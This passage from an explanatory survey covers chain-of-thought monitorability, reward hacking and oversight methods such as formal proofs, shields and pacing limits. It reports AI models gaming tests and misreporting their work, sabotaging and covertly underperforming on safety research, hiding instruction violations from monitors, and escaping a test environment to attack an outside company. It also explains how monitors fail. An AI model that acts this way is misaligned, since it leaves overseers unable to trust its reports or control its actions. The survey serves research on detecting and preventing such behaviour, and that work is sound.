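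Both measures reliably rose on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The title of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is similarly hopeful, presenting easier-to-monitor reasoning as a by-product of training with verifiable rewards, but Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this benefit depends on the task. They also found that both measures tended to rise more where the reasoning grew longer, so Ring-Zero's short solutions are not necessarily easier to audit.

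Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train the model to imitate a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning, which narrows its exploration at the start. The second was to reward the causal importance and sufficiency of the model's reasoning as well as correct answers. The second method needed no worked solutions, left the model free to find its own approach, and matched the accuracy of ordinary training. So, at least for small models and puzzles, a developer can get more informative reasoning without giving up free exploration or accuracy.

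### When the reward and the task differ

Reasoning can also mislead an auditor when the reward favours something other than what the instructions ask for. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) deliberately trained models with such rewards. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. The other two tasks were judging pairs of answers and writing code. For comparison, they also trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

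The models with faulty rewards learned to produce what earned the reward. They violated the instructions in 87 per cent of cases on average, compared with 5 per cent for the comparison models. But their reasoning mostly still addressed the task as stated. On the word-limit task, a model could write about staying within the limit and then produce an answer three times too long. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the cases where a model had violated the instructions.

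*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it correctly leaves alone. Deciding each case by coin toss would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Yan and Hewitt used a score of this kind to test whether a monitor could tell which reward a model had trained on. The monitor averaged 0.17, worse than a coin toss, because it so rarely flagged anything.

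Free exploration let the models discover what the reward favoured, but the faulty reward caused the mismatch, and nothing in training required the reasoning to mention it. The test was also difficult because the monitor was not given the final answers. Anyone with those answers could have caught the first problem by counting words. Most real tasks have no check that simple, and few real rewards contradict the instructions so completely.

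Yan and Hewitt reduced the problem without knowing in advance what was wrong with the reward. They collected answers that had earned high and low rewards during training and asked a language model to describe what earned a high reward. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model to earn the reward, then added it to the instructions during training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. In the programming task, one model trained this way wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The method makes a faulty reward visible, but someone still has to correct it.

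### Why grading the reasoning can backfire

Developers can respond to poor or worrying reasoning by grading it as well as the answer, but Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a chain of thought can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. The penalty applies to the text, so training can reduce the penalty by changing only the text. The auditor then sees fewer warning signs, although the system may be no safer. Yan and Hewitt cite several earlier studies in which this kind of pressure made reasoning less informative.

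Here, more freedom helps the auditor, because a model has less incentive to leave something out of its reasoning when it gains nothing by doing so. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training run in which the helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the harmlessness reward covered the reasoning too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describes readable reasoning as a possibly fragile opportunity for AI safety and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

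Not every reward for reasoning creates this problem. The language reward doesn't penalise any particular thought, and Yu and colleagues rewarded a connection between the text and the answer, which is what an auditor wants. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a more general version, which rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which can be written as

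I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model approves half of all loan applications. Before reading the reasoning, an observer faces one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. If the reasoning always makes the decision clear, the mutual information is one bit. If the model writes the same general remarks every time, it is zero.

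This method needs no monitor and no examples labelled good or bad, so it puts no direct pressure on the model to satisfy a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of compression, and it helped all three. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. By this measure alone, however, reasoning that only stated the decision would score as well as reasoning that explained it, so an auditor who wants to know why an applicant was refused would need more than a high score.

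### Readable reasoning in late 2026

In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that existing ways of overseeing AI largely worked, but its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warned that these methods relied on features that might not last, such as reasoning in text. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

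One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. AISI tested models on mathematics problems and estimated how long each problem would take a student who was strong at competitions. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Yu and colleagues found that written reasoning often mattered little on tasks a model could do without it, so there may now be more tasks on which auditors can learn little from the text.

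Free exploration is only part of the reason a model's reasoning becomes harder to audit. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to better pre-training and some changes in model design. It also finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. A developer that gave up reinforcement learning could therefore still produce a model whose written reasoning reveals less.

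Davies and Bearman propose one published measure for each of their five conditions. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of these measures, but none had published all five. OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and released the model anyway. Most of the published figures come from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw chains of thought. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw chains of thought. Companies have some reason to refuse, because the text sometimes contains dangerous information and competitors could use it to train their own models.

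## Does exploration also find behaviour that nobody wanted?

In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, the seekers learned to ride a box to the hiders' shelter by using a quirk of the simulation. The designers had not meant this to be possible, but it earned the same reward as climbing a ramp because both let the seekers see the hiders.

A search guided only by a score keeps whatever scores well. When it keeps a method the designers did not intend, researchers call this reward hacking.

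### Creatures that were supposed to jump

Reward hacking is older than language models. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 stories from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures. Their software makes copies with random changes, scores each one and breeds from the best. In one story, a researcher named Krcah wanted creatures that could jump:

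1. Krcah scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm.
2. It also occasionally produced tall towers that never moved. Their centre of gravity was high from the start, so they scored well by standing still.
3. Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now gained nothing from its height.
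4. Some new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times better. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Going by the scores alone, the creatures seemed to have become much better at jumping, and Krcah found the problem only by watching them move. Each rule had seemed reasonable for the kinds of creature Krcah had imagined, but the search was not limited to those.

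Another story is closer to how developers train language models today. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software, scored its candidate repairs by how many tests they passed. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests accepted because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scoring or banning certain behaviour, but had to discover each loophole first.

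### How training reinforces a shortcut

A language model trained on programming problems can exploit its tests in a similar way. Suppose that 2 of 16 attempts solve a problem and another passes by printing the answers the tests expect. The verifier gives all three a reward of 1. Under R1-Zero's training method, each gets a weight of +2.08, so training reinforces the shortcut as much as the real solutions. If only the shortcut succeeds on a harder problem, its weight is larger, so training reinforces cheating most strongly on the problems that the model can't yet solve.

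DeepSeek-AI tried to limit this by scoring reasoning tasks with fixed rules. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen language models exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to prevent this exploitation would also have taken more computation and complicated the process.

For general conversation, where no rule can check an answer, DeepSeek-AI used a learned reward model for helpfulness. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming problems. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

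As with the language reward, even a small difference in scores can have a large effect. If a reward model rates answers with bullet points slightly higher than equally helpful answers without them, the model being trained learns to use bullet points.

Auditing tools have the same weakness. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation separately. Under both, the auditor learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models without hidden behaviour to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms.

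### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on programming tests can lead a model to much worse behaviour. They took a pre-trained model and told it about ways to cheat, either in invented documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, choosing tasks where cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass.

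The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

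Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training also helped. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated almost every time. This suggests that cheating led to wider misbehaviour partly because the model was learning to defy its instructions, which does not happen when the instructions allow cheating.

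The researchers told the model about the tricks, so the experiment shows what can follow from reward hacking but provides little evidence about how easily a model discovers it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also cites later work in which permission to cheat still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

### Behaving well because someone is grading

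Fixing loopholes is not enough if the model has learned to look for them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking, which is an action, from reward-seeking, which is a reason for acting. A reward-seeking model works out what would earn a high reward and does that. It may notice that it could fake a test result, decide that the grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly. The designers wanted this behaviour, but it might change if the model thought the grader would miss the trick. Reward hacking can also occur without reward-seeking, since an agent in a boat-racing game can go round in circles to collect points without having any idea of what a reward is.

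An auditor who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether a model is following its instructions or its grader. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of the same model different beliefs about the grader by training them on invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use double quotation marks and the second will use single ones.

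They needed opposing preferences because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. Their measure is

gap = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

where R₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader prefers the opposite. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right one.

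They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap changed little.

The clearest example involved a promise to be honest that the model could keep only by failing its task:

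| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents. Its honesty in the other condition depended heavily on what it predicted would be rewarded. Good behaviour of this kind may disappear when nobody is grading, or when the grader makes mistakes.

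Learning to cheat also seems to strengthen reward-seeking. A model trained to reward-hack shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The effect may also depend on the training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. One attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that training with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

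### Why varied training may make it worse

Developers train models on many kinds of task because variety is supposed to produce general abilities. In hide-and-seek, for example, fewer strategies appeared when the starting layouts varied less. But variety may also favour general strategies that nobody wants.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

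Suppose a training run has 10,000 steps, split evenly among 10 kinds of task. If a method works for only one kind, the model gets 1,000 steps to practise it. With 100 kinds, it gets 100. But working out what the grader checks is useful on every task, so the model can practise that in all 10,000 steps either way.

*Physics of RL*, a separate blog post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant. Each time reward-seeking is made ten times rarer at the start, the variety needed for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor.

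Neither argument implies that variety is bad overall. A reader of *Physics of RL* commented that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, also transfers well between environments. Narrowing training to discourage reward-seeking would also discourage useful general skills.

Variety can also remove loopholes. In one of Lehman and colleagues' stories, researchers tried to evolve simulated animals that could learn which foods were poisonous. The animals did well while ignoring almost everything they could see, because food and poison always alternated and they only had to do the opposite of whatever had last been right. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. That worked because the trick depended on one pattern, but variety would not prevent a strategy of finding out what each new test rewards.

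The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because they show reward-seeking growing as a single run continued. A proper test would compare runs of the same length that differ in how varied their tasks are.

### Poor work with no known cause

Some unwanted behaviour does not obviously earn reward. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when presented as making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

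The poorer work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The company's monitors mostly missed the problem.

OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but it could not find the exact cause. It could compare the model with its predecessor and with earlier versions of itself, and it could repeat the same task under two descriptions. This showed what changed and roughly when. The failure to find the cause is serious because few outside auditors would have as much access. Without knowing the cause, a developer can't be confident that a correction has removed the problem, or that the next training run won't bring it back.

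### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The results in early December 2026 included:

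| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the estimates are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Cheating is common, but some of the most capable models cheat least, so it is not an inevitable result of capability.

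AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* supports this conclusion with tests of hacking skills. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks it depends heavily on how developers train a model, including how they train it to behave well. The reported rates are minimums, because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

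Training can also encourage good behaviour directly. OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and the model then scored better on several broader tests of behaviour. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

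A low rate of unwanted behaviour on one test may not carry over to another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's own simulated tests, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when the filters that block such activity were switched off.

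Models may also behave differently when they can recognise a test. Lehman and colleagues describe an early case involving digital organisms. A researcher named Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop reproducing while it ran. When Ofria made the inputs match normal conditions, some organisms still passed by using their faster methods only part of the time. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast they reproduced outside the test.

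Tests of single agents can also miss what happens in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. When given a new problem, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

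In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Even very low individual rates are therefore less reassuring. If each of 256 agents independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat about 87 per cent of the time, and the others could then copy it.

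## Can a system be left free to explore and still be checked?

Researchers discovered most of the shortcuts in Lehman and colleagues' stories only when they looked at what the search had produced. Inspecting the product is also the least restrictive way to supervise exploration, because it doesn't interfere with the search. Developers can also block certain actions while a system learns, stop the learning before anyone relies on the result, or let abilities grow only a little between tests. Some researchers would go further and avoid building systems that act freely.

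### Proofs that nobody had to follow

Checking the product works best in mathematics. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. With Lean, a widely used one, the work has three steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement.
2. A person or an AI model supplies a proof, found by any method at all.
3. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted.

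The kernel checks a proof the same way however it was found, even if a model found it after a billion failures, reasoning in a mixture of languages that nobody can read. The kernel is also small enough that other programmers have written independent versions as a cross-check.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. A theorem about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is easy to prove but worthless, because no such numbers exist. Lean's conventions can also mislead. For example, it defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, though the difference is smaller when the statement relies on pages of new definitions.

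On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two relied on a related construction, according to 金融界's Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

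Lean's kernel would reject an argument with such an error. But only about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves about 400 for people to read. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Mathematicians can't referee papers at that speed, so three withdrawals in a day are little evidence of how many errors remain.

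Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in theoretical computer science relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether n switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules that each involve three of them. Trying all the settings takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis held that every method needs time that grows exponentially with n. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Lean proof meant that computer scientists could rely on the result before they had a proof that was easy to follow.

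For some mathematicians, a correct result is not enough. 金融界 quotes a group of professional mathematicians who called the release of more than 700 documents at once a display of power rather than scholarship. They urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. A formal proof establishes that a theorem is true, but it may not help anyone see why. That may be a great loss to anyone who wants to learn from the theorem, though not to those who only need to use it.

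### Programs that evolve against a score

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for programs in a similar way (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It starts with a simple program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. Language models read some of the best programs found so far and propose changes. The evaluator scores the new versions, and a database keeps the highest-scoring ones, along with enough variety to stop the search from settling on one approach too early.

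One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method for this case, which follows from an algorithm published in 1969, needed 49. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra. Another result was a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred this rule to one from deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read, debug and predict a short piece of code. The free search therefore produced code that is easier to audit than the system that found it.

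The search will also exploit any weakness in the evaluator. The mathematician Terence Tao, who used AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, described one case on his blog in 2025. He and his colleagues wanted an arrangement of points in which certain distances were equal, but their evaluator also accepted distances that were very nearly equal. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made the differences between the distances too small for the evaluator to detect. Tao reported that it took considerable human effort to design an evaluator without such loopholes, for example one that used exact arithmetic.

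A complete specification leaves no such loophole. The program that passed its sorting tests by returning an empty list met the condition that the output be in order. A second condition, that the output contain exactly the items in the input, would have ruled out the empty list. But nobody can write a complete list of conditions for good medical advice or a fair hiring decision. The same is true of most of what people want from AI, so developers rely on learned reward models and human judges despite their weaknesses.

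Correct results can also be harmful. If an evaluator scores programs by whether they break into a computer, the ones that do will score highly. Checking candidates by trying them out is safe only if a bad one does no damage during the trial. A faulty sorting program can fail harmlessly on an isolated computer, but a faulty controller for a real robot may destroy the robot.

### Blocking moves during learning

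Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for finding good solutions without trying a catastrophic one. They suggest a simple benchmark in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without evaluating any that involve crashing into a wall.

Shielding lets a system explore while being checked, when people can describe the danger exactly. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place a filter, called a shield, between the learner and its environment. The designers write the safety rule in formal logic and supply a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm computes which moves could lead to a violation, immediately or later. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe moves or let the learner choose and replace only unsafe choices.

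Take a robot learning to reach a goal on this grid, where it can move one square up, down, left or right:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | floor | floor | goal |
| B | floor | floor | ice | pit |

Any move from the ice sends the robot sliding into the pit. To find the safe squares, the algorithm starts with W₀, which contains every square except the pit, and repeatedly applies the rule

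Wᵢ₊₁ = the squares in Wᵢ from which at least one move is certain to end in Wᵢ

The first round removes B3 because every move from it ends in the pit. The second round removes nothing, so the remaining six squares are safe. Of the 15 moves available from those squares, the shield blocks the three that leave them: down from A4, down from A3, and right from B2. A filter that checked only one move ahead would block just the step from A4 into the pit. It would let the robot onto the ice at B3, where it could no longer avoid the pit.

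Within these limits the robot can learn any route, and it never has to fall into the pit to learn to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulations, including grid worlds, a car and a water tank. They also set out conditions under which a shielded learner still converges on the best behaviour the shield allows. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about agents that must try everything does not apply to a shielded learner, because the learner gives up any method that requires a blocked move.

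The guarantee depends on the map. If B2 were also icy but unmarked, the shield would still let the robot move right from B1, and the robot could slide across B2 and B3 into the pit even though the shield had worked as designed. For an AI agent on a computer, nobody has anything close to a full map. A shield can enforce a rule that software can test, such as a ban on deleting files the agent did not create. That ban would have saved the file that another team was still using in Gray Swan's test, though it would also have ruled out some legitimate ways of freeing up space. No filter can enforce "do not mislead the customer" with the same certainty.

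Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, suggest combining shields with open-ended search. They also propose keeping each new product within a set distance of what is already known, and giving the search a "complexity budget" so that people can keep up with it. They argue that such a system can still explore everything inside the boundary. The difficulty is measuring distance. A small change to a molecule can turn a medicine into a poison, and the poison would still fall within the limit if the measure ignored toxicity.

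### Exploring first and freezing afterwards

A developer can also let a model explore during training, then fix its parameters and test the fixed version. Europe's aviation guidance requires models to stop learning before approval. A similar practice applies to medical devices, though the FDA's change plans allow limited exceptions. A fixed model can't learn in use, but its test results still apply to the version people are using.

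Developers usually test the most capable models for abilities they have named in advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests that simulate a large part of an attack. In one example, novices carry out a harmless version of the main steps towards a biological weapon, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

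Even thorough testing can miss a failure rate that matters when a system has many users. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that could mean up to about 1,000 failures daily. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

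A system can keep changing after its parameters are frozen. AlphaEvolve keeps finding new programs even though its language models do not learn while it runs. The OpenClaw agent that added instructions to its own configuration file changed its behaviour without any new training. A tester therefore has to fix the memory, tools and instructions too, or test how the whole system changes over time. Freezing also comes too late to prevent harm during training and testing, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

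Companies often justify releasing a model by showing that it fails at tasks a dangerous model could do, which puts an upper bound on its abilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the best models fail fewer and fewer tests. It suggests using problems that nobody has solved. These reveal new strengths, as OpenAI's manuscripts did, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the problem may be too hard for anyone or have no solution.

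The shortage matters because 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many such commitments are if-then promises to add a safeguard once a test finds a certain ability. If the test fails to detect the ability, the company never has to add the safeguard. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that these commitments give them.

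### Smaller steps between tests

Requiring each new model to be only slightly more capable than the last one tested should also make any surprise smaller. This rule leaves developers free to choose their methods but limits how fast they can advance. To enforce it, someone has to measure how much more capable each new model is.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how well a base model predicts text. Developers would agree on a level of pre-training loss (the logarithm of perplexity) that none of them would go below until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to reading the model's chain of thought. He expects important new abilities as the loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

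The time available for safety work between limits would depend on how fast loss is falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would take about 11 months to get from a loss of 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, and about seven weeks at the later rate.

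Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

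| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3 the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that is roughly a year and a half of progress. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 is more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most.

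Reinforcement learning is also the stage in which a model explores. A limit on loss would therefore leave exploration unrestricted and give developers a reason to rely on it more, as Lorica (2026) also points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

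The other drawback Kaplan lists is that a company could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Comparing companies is difficult even if they are all honest, because their models divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 90 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second appears to have reached the range that concerns Pachocki. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion.

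Risk may also rise more with some reductions in loss than with others of the same size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers might one day use early-warning signals within a training run to decide when to pause, but so far these signals work only for simple abilities that researchers already understand.

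Kaplan would add three measurements to loss: a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these would catch much of what loss misses, but outsiders would have to trust the numbers. The evaluation organisation METR studied the third at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

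Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. This avoids measuring ability, but someone must decide which work counts. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. A limit on computing would slow both reinforcement learning and pre-training, but it could not stop a company from finding more efficient methods. The only such step Faisal reports a company taking by early December 2026 was Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model by six weeks.

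### Acting only with a proof of safety

Some researchers think these measures are too weak for very capable systems, because tests can only sample what a system might do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such a system should act only when it comes with a guarantee. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
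- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it does not.

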